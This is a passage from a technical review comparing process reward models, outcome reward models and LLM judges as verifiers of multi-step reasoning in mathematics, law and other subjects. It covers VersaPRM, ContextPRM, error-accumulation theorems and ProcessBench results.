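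The fairest comparison is with LlamaPRM800K, because VersaPRM is the same model with extra training. That training added 6.96 points in law and 3.83 in philosophy, as the argument for broader data predicts. However, it also added 3.47 points in mathematics, more than in nine of the other 13 subjects. LlamaPRM800K was already trained on mathematics, so exposure to a new subject can't explain that improvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated both the new training solutions and the test solutions, using questions from the same benchmark. VersaPRM may therefore have partly learned what mistakes that model makes on multiple-choice questions.

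Zeng and colleagues addressed this objection by training one copy of LlamaPRM800K on only the mathematics portion of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. Both copies trained on questions in the same format and solutions from the same generator, but the one trained on the random sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. VersaPRM also still outperformed the mathematics PRMs when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the test solutions. So familiarity with the format or with one small generator doesn't fully explain the improvement, and the mixture of subjects contributed to it.

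The base model's knowledge seems to limit how much the extra data can help. When Zeng and colleagues started from a PRM built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the same 14-subject training gave worse results, which they attributed to the model's weaker general knowledge. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also gained less than the 8-billion-parameter one.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports a similar result for another small model, a standard PRM built on Qwen2.5-3B and trained on the VersaPRM data. When used to choose the best of 16 solutions, this PRM reached 60.7% in health and 48.0% in history. Majority voting reached 63.36% and 49.20% in Zeng and colleagues' table. The two papers may have drawn different solutions from the test set, so small differences mean little. Still, training on data that included both subjects apparently wasn't enough to make the PRM useful in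 them.

Zeng and colleagues also gave the 14-subject training to a plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had never seen the human mathematics labels. It did worse than VersaPRM in mathematics but about as well in other subjects. If step-by-step supervision in mathematics taught a general skill of checking, we'd expect VersaPRM to have some advantage in philosophy or biology.

Broader training data doesn't remove every bias either. *CoLD* (2025) describes a method for correcting PRMs whose scores are influenced by the length of a step. Applied to VersaPRM, the correction raised accuracy and shortened the selected answers in several subjects, including biology, economics and philosophy. VersaPRM had been trained on all of these subjects and evidently still had some of this bias.

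### Training a PRM to judge coherence

Broader training data is expensive if each new subject needs its own labelled errors. In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get more out of the same data by training the PRM to judge whether each step follows from the one before, rather than whether the step's facts are right.

Where an ordinary PRM reads the question $q$ and every step up to $s_t$, ContextPRM reads only the question, the previous step and the current one:

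$$f(q, s_1, \dots, s_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad f(q, s_{t-1}, s_t)$$

Zhang and colleagues kept VersaPRM's 84,098 training solutions and its starting point, a Llama model trained on human-labelled mathematics. They had GPT-4o mini relabel the solutions under criteria that also penalise non sequiturs, contradictions and irrelevant detours. In 43% of the solutions, GPT-4o mini marked the first error at an earlier step than the old labels did, or marked an error where they had none. These include a quarter of the solutions previously labelled error-free.

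With weighted voting, ContextPRM gained 5.4 points over majority voting across all 14 subjects. In the nine furthest from mathematics, which include law, history and philosophy, it gained 6.5 points, against 2.2 for VersaPRM and 0.5 for the mathematics PRMs. If the subjects count equally, these averages imply a gain of about 3.4 points across mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science. In mathematics itself, ContextPRM was 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. (Zeng and colleagues give VersaPRM a gain of 3.31 points in the same nine subjects with 16 solutions per question, so the 6.5 is best compared only with the other figures from the same experiment.)

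It's less clear that ContextPRM judges coherence. Its labelling criteria still count a factual error as a bad step, and some of its successes depend on factual knowledge. One question is which vitamin the body needs for beta-oxidation, which breaks down fatty acids. The solution claims that biotin is essential to this process and so gives biotin as the answer. The reasoning is coherent, but the claim is false, and the correct answer is riboflavin. ContextPRM gave the false claim a score of 0.01, while VersaPRM gave it 0.98. A scorer that judged only coherence would have passed it, just as it would pass the argument that dates the repeal of the Corn Laws to 1832.

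The new labels may also have brought in information about the final answer. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues kept the steps after the first error and labelled them all incorrect. A last step such as "The answer is (H)" therefore gets a bad label whenever an earlier step was wrong, even if it follows from the step before. Predicting that label requires estimating whether H is a plausible answer to the question, which is close to what an ORM does. This can't be the full explanation, because training a PRM on the new labels with the ordinary input added only 0.84 points outside the mathematical subjects. The narrower input with the old labels added 1.07, and the two changes together added 4.3. Zhang and colleagues don't establish why the combined gain is so much larger than the sum of the separate gains.

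ContextPRM can miss two kinds of error. The first is a false statement that fits its surroundings, if the base model doesn't know the fact. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a solution attaches the description of level 4 to level 3 of a scale that rates patients' cognitive functioning after a brain injury, and ContextPRM scored that step 0.99. The second is a failure to apply a relevant rule. In a law example, one of three friends punches a man at a football match, and one of the three, the man doesn't know which, hits him with a bottle. The solution reasons that he can't recover damages from the friend who punched him because he can't prove who used the bottle. This overlooks the rule that people acting together can each be liable, but ContextPRM scored the step that introduced the mistake 0.98. It scored the final answer 0.11, so the minimum rule would still have marked the solution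 down, though not because ContextPRM had detected the error.

ContextPRM can also miss contradictions between distant steps, because it compares each step only with the previous one and the question. Suppose a solution establishes in its second step that a contract was never signed, discusses damages for two steps, and then relies on the signature in its fifth. ContextPRM cannot detect the contradiction unless the question itself reveals that nobody signed. Long arguments contain many such dependencies, but multiple-choice solutions, which average about six steps in this dataset, hardly test them.

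### Subjects left out of training

VersaPRM's training set covers every test subject, though it contains none of the test questions. Its result in law therefore shows that a PRM can learn to check law questions by training on other law questions, which is useful for building a law scorer but isn't transfer. The comparison between the mathematics portion and the random sample doesn't establish whether broader data improves transfer either, because the random sample also covered the test subjects.

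The direct test would be to train on 13 subjects, measure the gain over majority voting on the 14th, and repeat this for each subject. If a PRM trained without law still gained six or seven points in law, training on many subjects would have taught it something general. If it gained only one point, as LlamaPRM800K did, developers would need labels for each new subject. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran this test, although both had the data for it.

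Zhang and colleagues came closest with the opposite experiment. They trained separate copies of ContextPRM on one subject each and tested every copy on all the subjects. The average gains over majority voting were:

| Training subject | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Psychology | 3.6 |
| Philosophy | 3.4 |
| Health | 2.9 |
| Physics | 1.7 |
| History | 1.2 |

These averages include the subject each copy trained on, but that subject can't account for much of the gain. Even if the psychology copy gained ten points in psychology, it would still need to gain about 3.1 points on average in the other 13 subjects to reach an overall average of 3.6. So the gains transfer to subjects missing from the new training data, at least within one benchmark and with the same generator and labelling model throughout.

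This result supports only part of the case for broad data. The starting model had seen human step labels only in mathematics, and adding a single well-chosen subject brought its gain to 3.6 points, two thirds of what ContextPRM gained from all 14. That suggests mathematics alone is too narrow, but not that a PRM needs training in every subject where it will be used. Zhang and colleagues think training on philosophy and psychology helps more because their solutions depend on logic, whereas history depends on facts. The amount of data could also matter. Zeng and colleagues aimed for up to 500 questions per subject but ended up with 5,750 in total rather than 7,000, so some subjects had less training data than others.

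Broad data may not be the only remedy either. The benchmark *ToolPRMBench* (2026) compares three ways of training PRMs for AI agents that use software tools, testing each on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. It finds that training designed for tool use matters, but also that reinforcement learning looks promising where the PRM has to generalise beyond its training data.

Broad training data also doesn't guarantee success on hard questions. *GPRM* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter PRM with several reward models trained on preferences, most of them much larger. On GPQA, the small PRM scored 0.58 and the others scored between 0.53 and 0.59. If these scores are the share of answer pairs ranked correctly, guessing would give 0.5, so none of these models is much help with graduate-level science.

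The benefit of broad data may not depend on step labels. Lee and colleagues reused the questions from VersaPRM's training and test sets and found that ORMs trained on the same 14 subjects did as well as PRMs.

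## The case for supervising by final outcome

If ORMs do as well as PRMs across 14 subjects, developers could avoid labelling individual steps. An outcome label means the same thing in law as in algebra, whereas a step label depends on someone's view of what counts as an error. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues say this gives ORMs a clear advantage in generalisation.

To test the idea, Lee and colleagues trained four reward models under one protocol: a discriminative ORM, a discriminative PRM, a generative ORM and a generative PRM. All four started from the same base models and learned from the same pool of solutions. In mathematics, the solutions and step labels came from the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues. For the 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues reused the solutions and automatic step labels used to train VersaPRM. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote four checks of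 each solution for the generative models to learn from.

The mathematics results agreed with earlier work. When choosing among 16 solutions to school and competition problems, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and the smaller of two discriminative ORMs did worse than majority voting. The generative models did better than the discriminative ones, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM. However, the outcome labels were unusual. Lee and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if the human annotators had found no fault in any step, so even the ORMs benefited from step labels.

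### Results across 14 subjects

The discriminative PRM lost its lead outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly when each reward model, built on a 14-billion-parameter base model, chose one of 16 solutions. The last column gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct solution among the 16, which is the highest score any reward model could achieve.

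| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.35 | 61.13 | 60.32 | 65.29 | 59.66 | 83.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.51 | 67.96 | 68.02 | 70.06 | 67.44 | 84.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.54 | 64.93 | 64.88 | 69.96 | 64.34 | 85.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.01 | 61.93 | 61.27 | 64.59 | 62.22 | 73.18 |
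| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.04 | 72.18 | 72.63 | 76.02 | 73.79 | 90.21 |
| Average gain over voting | | 6.5 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 6.4 | |

The two discriminative models score within a point of each other with every generator. The generative ORM beats the next best model by two to five points with every generator, and Lee and colleagues found no subject in which it did notably worse than the others.

They describe the generative PRM as uncompetitive, which is true in comparison with the generative ORM. Compared with the two discriminative models, it came last with three of the five generators and ahead of both with the other two. When there were only four solutions to choose from, it came last with all five.

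These results support outcome supervision, but less strongly than the generative ORM's lead suggests. The discriminative ORM learned from the same outcome labels but gained 3.6 points less on average, which means much of the lead comes from writing out the verification. The generative models also trained on text written by a 32-billion-parameter model, whereas the discriminative models saw only labels. When models are compared fairly, with others of the same form, outcome supervision made no difference to the discriminative models and added 3.7 points for the generative ones.

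Lee and colleagues then tested the same reward models on three harder or more specialised sets of questions: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams). The generative ORM was best on GPQA-Diamond. On the medical and law exams, both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones. On those exams, the generative ORM beat the generative PRM when SmolLM3-3B wrote the solutions and roughly tied with it when Gemma-2-9B did. Lee and colleagues left out the other three generators because they did so badly on these two exams, even compared with guessing.

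The training data already covered science, health and law, so these are new tests on subjects the reward models had already seen. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues held out a subject. Lee and colleagues trained separate reward models on each subject, but tested each one only on its own subject. Both discriminative models did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, and the ORM's performance fell slightly more than the PRM's. The generative models did only slightly worse and sometimes improved.

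Because the training and test subjects match, this experiment measures how much data each kind of reward model needs, not whether it transfers. History had only 81 training questions, compared with 498 in psychology, which may explain why ContextPRM gained least from training on history alone. But training on philosophy, with only 199 questions, worked nearly as well as training on psychology.

### Errors that add up over long solutions

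One of Lee and colleagues' explanations for the PRMs' weaker results is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, and accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. A sound solution of $T$ steps then passes with probability $0.98^T$:

| Steps | Chance of accepting a sound solution |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 60 | 30% |

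An ORM gives one verdict on the whole solution, so length doesn't automatically count against it.

Lee and colleagues put this argument into three theorems. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, and let $\hat u_t$ be the PRM's estimate. If the score of a solution is the product of its step scores, the logarithm of the score is a sum, and so is its error:

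$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = \log \hat u_t - \log u_t$$

The theorems for PRMs assume that the random part of $\delta_t$ has an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$ per step. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below $-\rho$, which limits how far neighbouring errors can cancel out. Finally, $\sigma^2$ must exceed $2k\rho$. Under these assumptions, Theorem 4.2 states that the expected squared error of a discriminative PRM grows at least in proportion to length:

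$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Theorem 4.3 gives a higher bound for a generative PRM, because sampling a written check adds at least $\tau^2$ to the variance of each step:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 + \tau^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

For ORMs, Theorem 4.1 bounds the squared error $\epsilon^2$ from above:

$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2] \le \tau_{\text{ORM}}^2 + \beta^2$$

Here $\tau_{\text{ORM}}^2$ is a cap on the variance and $\beta^2$ is the average squared bias. Lee and colleagues conclude that an ORM's error stays bounded however long the solution is.

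Much of this contrast comes from the theorems' assumptions. The ORM theorem assumes that the variance has a bound that doesn't depend on length, which is most of its conclusion. One verdict on a 60-step legal argument could easily be less reliable than one on a five-step argument, though. The PRM theorems assume that every stretch of reasoning adds noise. But a trained discriminative PRM always gives the same solution the same scores, so the noise would have to come from elsewhere, such as differences between training runs.

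The theorems also don't cover taking the lowest step score, which is how Lee and colleagues scored solutions with the discriminative PRM. If each step's log score is off by at most $e$, the log of the lowest score is also off by at most $e$, so the error need not grow in proportion to the solution's length.

The 2% example applies to the minimum when a PRM accepts or rejects a solution by comparing its score with a threshold. Best-of-N has no threshold, so it goes wrong only if the PRM marks down correct solutions more than incorrect ones, which could happen if the correct ones are longer.

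The experiments give a further reason to doubt that accumulation explains the discriminative PRM's results. Taking the product of the step scores instead of the minimum changed accuracy by less than half a point with every generator. Using only the last step's score, which leaves nothing to accumulate, made accuracy worse with all five. (The last-step scores have their own weakness, since they are extrapolations whenever an earlier step was wrong.)

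Solution length seems to matter for the generative PRM. When Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by number of steps, from one or two up to 162, both PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs at telling right answers from wrong ones as solutions got longer. Across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only 14 subjects, a correlation beyond about ±0.53 is unlikely to be due to chance, so only the generative PRM's result stands out. This fits how the generative PRM works, because it stops checking at the first step it rejects.

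### Solutions that recover from a mistake

The theorems assume that if the final step is correct, all the earlier ones are too. But in ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions reach the right answer despite containing at least one incorrect step. When Lee and colleagues tested how well PRMs judge whether the final answer is right, the PRMs did particularly badly on these solutions. Moving from a base model of 1.5 billion parameters to one of 7 billion made the ORMs better at judging them but the PRMs worse.

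Lee and colleagues suggest that larger PRMs adhere more closely to the training convention of treating a solution as failed after its first error. But this test also favours lenient scorers. Every solution in it has a correct final answer, so a scorer that accepted everything would get full marks, and a PRM loses marks when it correctly spots a faulty step and rejects the solution. The larger PRMs may have done worse because they were better at finding errors.

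The ORMs also can't have learned from their labels that a solution may recover from a mistake, because in mathematics those labels counted any faulty step as failure. They may have accepted some of the solutions because they overlooked the mistake. But when Lee and colleagues kept the final step and replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' performance dropped significantly, most of all for the larger ORMs, so they weren't simply recognising the right answer.

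The 15.3% also mixes two kinds of solution. One might contain a slip that is later corrected, such as 7 × 8 = 54 changed to 56. Another might contain two mistakes that cancel out. It's best to accept both when picking an answer, but when training a generator, a high score for the second would reinforce bad reasoning, the flaw in outcome labels that Cobbe and colleagues pointed out.

It's not known how often solutions recover from errors in law or medicine. Lee and colleagues measured this only in mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, because a count based on automatic labels would depend on how reliable those labels were. Recovery is a good reason to worry about PRMs that score long, self-correcting reasoning, but it hasn't been shown to cause the results across the 14 subjects.

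### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

A simpler explanation is that the step labels outside mathematics are worse. Lee and colleagues tested how much this could matter by randomly flipping some of the human labels for mathematics, varying the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step. The discriminative PRM got much worse at judging answers to school problems, while the generative PRM declined less. Random flips only roughly imitate the real problem, since some errors in automatic labels are probably systematic.

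They also tried improving the real labels by having Gemini 2.0 Flash, a more recent language model, relabel the training solutions. Its labels replaced about 60% of the originals, and a parsing problem prevented them from replacing the rest. With the new labels, the discriminative PRM's accuracy at choosing among 16 solutions rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM in the same experiment. So better labels may restore a small advantage for step supervision, but the discriminative PRM remained well below the generative ORM's 70.0%.

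The generative PRM also lost more of its training data to filtering than the generative ORM did. Lee and colleagues kept a written check for the generative ORM if its final verdict matched the outcome label. A check for the generative PRM had to match every step label up to the first error. A single mismatch was enough to discard the check, and longer solutions gave more chances for one. This is the same compounding as in the 2% example. Overall, 51.1% of solutions survived filtering for the generative ORM and 28.0% for the generative PRM. In engineering, where solutions are long, the figures were 37.0% and 13.5%.

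As a result, the generative PRM learned mostly from short solutions. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps by which one would have to lengthen or shorten the training solutions to give them the same distribution of lengths as the test solutions:

| Training data | All subjects | Law | Chemistry | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
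| Before filtering | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.393 | 1.234 |
| Generative ORM | 0.532 | 0.089 | 1.128 | 3.611 |
| Generative PRM | 3.083 | 1.284 | 6.922 | 12.735 |

Across subjects, the generative PRM gained less where this distance was larger (correlation −0.63). But subjects with long solutions also differ in other ways, such as how much calculation they need, so the correlation alone doesn't show that filtering caused the smaller gains.

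Lee and colleagues got a weaker result from a direct test, in which they relaxed the rule so that a check of a wrong solution could place the error at a different step from the label. The share of surviving solutions rose to 45.5%, and the distance fell by about a third, to 2.001. But accuracy with 16 solutions rose by only 0.56 points, from 64.3% to 64.8%, which closed little of the generative ORM's lead of almost six points. Either the remaining mismatch causes most of the deficit, or the deficit has another cause.

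### Checking steps without step labels

Checking steps may still be useful, since the generative ORM succeeds while doing it. It is prompted to grade the solution by "verifying correctness step by step", and its written checks do go through the reasoning. But it is trained without step labels, so it can accept a solution that corrects an early slip, and it isn't trained to match doubtful labels on the steps of a law answer.

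*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) took this further with a method called TIPS. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It checks each solution several times, and training reinforces the checks whose final prediction was correct. The step labels never affect the reward. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score at finding the first error in ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The best PRM trained on step labels in the comparison had 72 billion parameters and scored 78.3.

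Outcome labels alone weren't enough. Two older methods that infer step scores from outcomes without writing anything out scored below 30 when trained on the same 3,200 solutions. Fan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why writing out the check should help. Let $Z$ be the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the model represents internally before it starts writing. If the model predicts the outcome wrongly with probability $P_e$, then

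$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information the written reasoning adds about which steps are correct. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is how uncertain the outcome was beforehand, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is how uncertain the outcome remains once all the step labels are known.

The last term could weaken the guarantee outside mathematics. Suppose half the solutions are sound, and the model can't tell which beforehand but then predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. If faulty solutions always give wrong answers, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If faulty solutions reach the right answer 20% of the time, as they might in a multiple-choice law exam, that minimum falls to 0.14 bits.

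Fan and colleagues expected weaker results where steps determine the outcome less tightly, and they found smaller gains for AI agents that use tools over several turns. Accuracy at finding the first error, averaged over four agent benchmarks, rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the base model. They didn't test the method in law, medicine or history.

Written checks also take longer. Lee and colleagues report scoring times per solution of 0.0005 seconds for either discriminative model, 0.0571 seconds for the generative ORM and 0.0306 seconds for the generative PRM. The generative PRM saves time by stopping at the first error. At those speeds, scoring their main test set of 248,836 solutions would take about two minutes with a discriminative model and about four hours with the generative ORM. A developer could recover some of that time by sampling fewer solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the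 generator, the generative ORM reached 63.8% with four solutions to choose from, while the discriminative ORM needed eight to reach 64.0%.

### What theory promises when the data cover the task

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that outcome labels don't always need far more data than step labels, although the credit-assignment argument suggests they should. In its setting, a task has $H$ steps, and taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$ earns a reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$. Step-level data record every reward, while outcome data record only the total. A policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ has already produced all the data, and the aim is to evaluate or train a different policy, $\pi$.

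How well this can work depends on whether the old policy tried the things the new one does. Jia and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{h}\, \sup_{s_h,\, a_h} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_h, a_h)}$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s_h$ and takes action $a_h$ there. If the new policy does this 30% of the time and the old one does it 3% of the time, the coefficient is at least 10. If the new policy ever does it and the old one never does, the coefficient is infinite.

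A stricter coefficient, $C_{\text{traj}}$, compares the probabilities of whole attempts instead of single steps. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, the new policy always takes the first, and the choice doesn't affect which state comes next. Then $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, but $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Learning from outcome data had seemed to require coverage of whole attempts, because each label applies to a whole attempt.

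Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals. With high probability, the fitted rewards $\hat r$ then predict the value of a new policy to within

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the predicted one, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the method considers, and it has to include the true one.

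The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. A fitted reward might overrate the first half of every attempt by 0.3 and underrate the second half by 0.3, and the totals would still match. But many attempts pass through the same halfway state and then continue differently. If all their totals match, every continuation from that state must be off by about the same amount, and every route into it by about the opposite amount. So if a new policy joins the first half of one attempt to the second half of another at that state, the fitted reward still gives roughly the right total.

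This mechanism works for a robot or a board game, where different histories can lead to the same position. In a language model, the state is usually all the text so far, so once two solutions differ, they never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the level of individual tokens, the small units in which language models write, $C_{\text{sa}}$ essentially reduces to $C_{\text{traj}}$. Guarantees for step labels depend on the same coefficient, so outcome labels are no worse, but neither guarantee is then very useful.

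The theorem establishes that outcome labels needn't be much less efficient than step labels where the training data cover the task. It can't support the claim that ORMs are safer outside their training domain. If the training data contain only algebra and the new task is contract law, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Even there, the result depends on rewards adding up across steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that when they do, outcome labels add one factor of $H$, which no algorithm can avoid. When an attempt succeeds only if every step does, learning may require on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even with good coverage. For example, if a lock has 20 switches and the only feedback is whether it opens, someone flipping switches at random will need about a million attempts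 to open it. Feedback on each switch would reveal the combination almost at once.

A mathematical proof is like the lock because one invalid step ruins it. Language models solve problems far more often than random switching opens locks, so the worst case is not typical. It still shows that outcome labels have no general guarantee.

Other theoretical work also finds an advantage for step feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own data. It constructs a problem with only two steps in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more attempts than step feedback as the reward function gets more complex. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, reports that step labels were 6.7 times as sample-efficient on chains of 20 steps, and recommends them when no step is redundant.

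### Rewards during training

Jia and colleagues also warn developers who label steps by sampling continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does, that adding up the estimated chances of success during training can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a generator can take either of two approaches to a problem. The familiar approach has an 80% chance of success after each of three steps. The unusual one has a 30% chance after the first step, 60% after the second and 100% after the third. The sums are 2.4 and 1.9, so the familiar approach earns more reward even though it succeeds less often.

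Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change in the chance of success at each step avoids this problem. The changes add up to 0.3 for the familiar approach and 0.5 for the unusual one. Developers can therefore turn outcome data into useful step rewards if they reward progress and can run continuations from intermediate steps. This costs little when software can check the final answer, but more when an expert must judge each result.

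The experiments on training are less favourable to outcome supervision than those on selection. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a small language model's accuracy on GSM8K from 33.1% to 63.7% with step rewards, and to 53.8% with outcome rewards. A mixture that gave outcomes 90% of the weight reached 49.3%, less than either alone. This irregularity suggests that the numbers might change by several points if the training were repeated, but the ten-point gap between step and outcome rewards is harder to attribute to chance.

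*Rewarding the Scientific Process* reports a similar advantage outside pure mathematics. An AI system for data analysis trained with step-level rewards scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data analysis benchmarks, and did better than the same system trained with outcome rewards alone. Under outcome rewards, the system's behaviour became less varied and its reward stopped rising after 200 training steps. Step-level rewards can still separate better attempts from worse ones when all of them fail, which outcome rewards can't do. But the step scores came from a PRM built specifically for data analysis, so this advantage depends on having a PRM that already works in the subject.

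## The case for a general-purpose language model as judge

Every approach so far needs labelled training data, and a developer who moves from data analysis to law has to collect more, whereas an LLM judge needs only a prompt. People who favour judges argue that a model trained on nearly everything isn't confined to a narrow domain. The date of the Corn Laws' repeal, for example, probably appears many times in a large language model's training data. Reward models are often built on small models, which are cheaper to run but retain fewer facts.

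Developers can also give a judge its criteria in words. They can add a sentence to the prompt saying that harmless rounding is acceptable, whereas stopping Kamoi and colleagues' PRM from marking it down would take new labels and more training. Judges also improve without any work by their users. A reward model stays the same until someone retrains it, but a developer can switch to a new general-purpose model on the day of its release.

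### Ways of running a judge

The simplest method is pointwise scoring, in which the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and picks the better one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tried both methods for a benchmark called JETTS. In their pairwise procedure, the judge sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges tend to favour one position. An answer earns a point if it wins both times, and each answer earns half a point if the judge changes its mind. The answer with the most points wins. For $N$ answers, this takes

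$$2 \cdot \frac{N(N-1)}{2} = N(N-1)$$

judgements, or 90 for ten answers. Pointwise scoring takes ten.

The extra judgements can be worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues had four general-purpose models answer the hardest MATH problems, and a 70-billion-parameter judge called SFR-Judge chose among ten answers to each. Average accuracy across the four models was 55.2% with pairwise comparison, 48.6% with pointwise scoring, and 47.2% for a single answer without any selection. Pointwise scoring did worse than pairwise comparison because the judges were lenient and often gave several of the ten answers the same top mark, which left the choice among those answers to chance.

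A judge can also read a solution with numbered steps and report the first wrong step, or that there is none. A single reading doesn't rank two solutions that both pass, but if the judge reads each solution several times, the share of readings in which it finds no error can serve as a score.

Some prompts include a reference answer, which makes the task much easier because the judge can compare a solution with it instead of solving the problem itself. A reference answer helps with labelling training data or grading an exam, but nobody has one when choosing among solutions to a new question.

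Other prompts include a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives GPT-5 three criteria (logic, accuracy and depth) and has it compare how two generators, each trained with a different reward model, answer 100 prompts. The paper justifies relying on GPT-5 by citing research on how well its verdicts agree with people's, but one of the cited studies is from 2023, two years before GPT-5 came out. Switching judges therefore takes some work, because agreement with people has to be measured again for each new model.

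### Finding errors in mathematics

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared judges directly with PRMs in *ProcessBench*. They collected 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets that reach Olympiad level, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the first error in each solution. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed.

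The benchmark's score combines two accuracies. Let $a_{\text{err}}$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the scorer finds the right first error, and $a_{\text{ok}}$ the share of sound solutions that it passes. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}$$

A scorer that passes everything gets zero. Llama-3.3-70B passed 94.1% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions but found only 31.0% of the errors, which gives it a score of 46.7 out of 100. Here are some of the other results:

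| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM with human labels, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
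| QwQ-32B-Preview as judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini as judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best judge, o1-mini, beat every PRM on every set, and its lead grew as the problems got harder. From MATH to Omni-MATH, its score fell by 6.5 points, while the score of the PRM trained on human labels fell by 18.3 and the Skywork PRM's fell by 32.6. On OlympiadBench, another hard set, the Skywork PRM accepted only 31.9% of sound solutions and found only 17.9% of the errors.

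Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons why a general-purpose model may judge steps better than these PRMs. The general-purpose model can reason about a step before giving a verdict, whereas these PRMs score it immediately. And PRMs trained on sampled continuations learn from labels based on the assumption that steps leading to a right answer are sound. That assumption is less reliable on harder problems. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% contained an error in GSM8K, compared with 51.8% in Omni-MATH.

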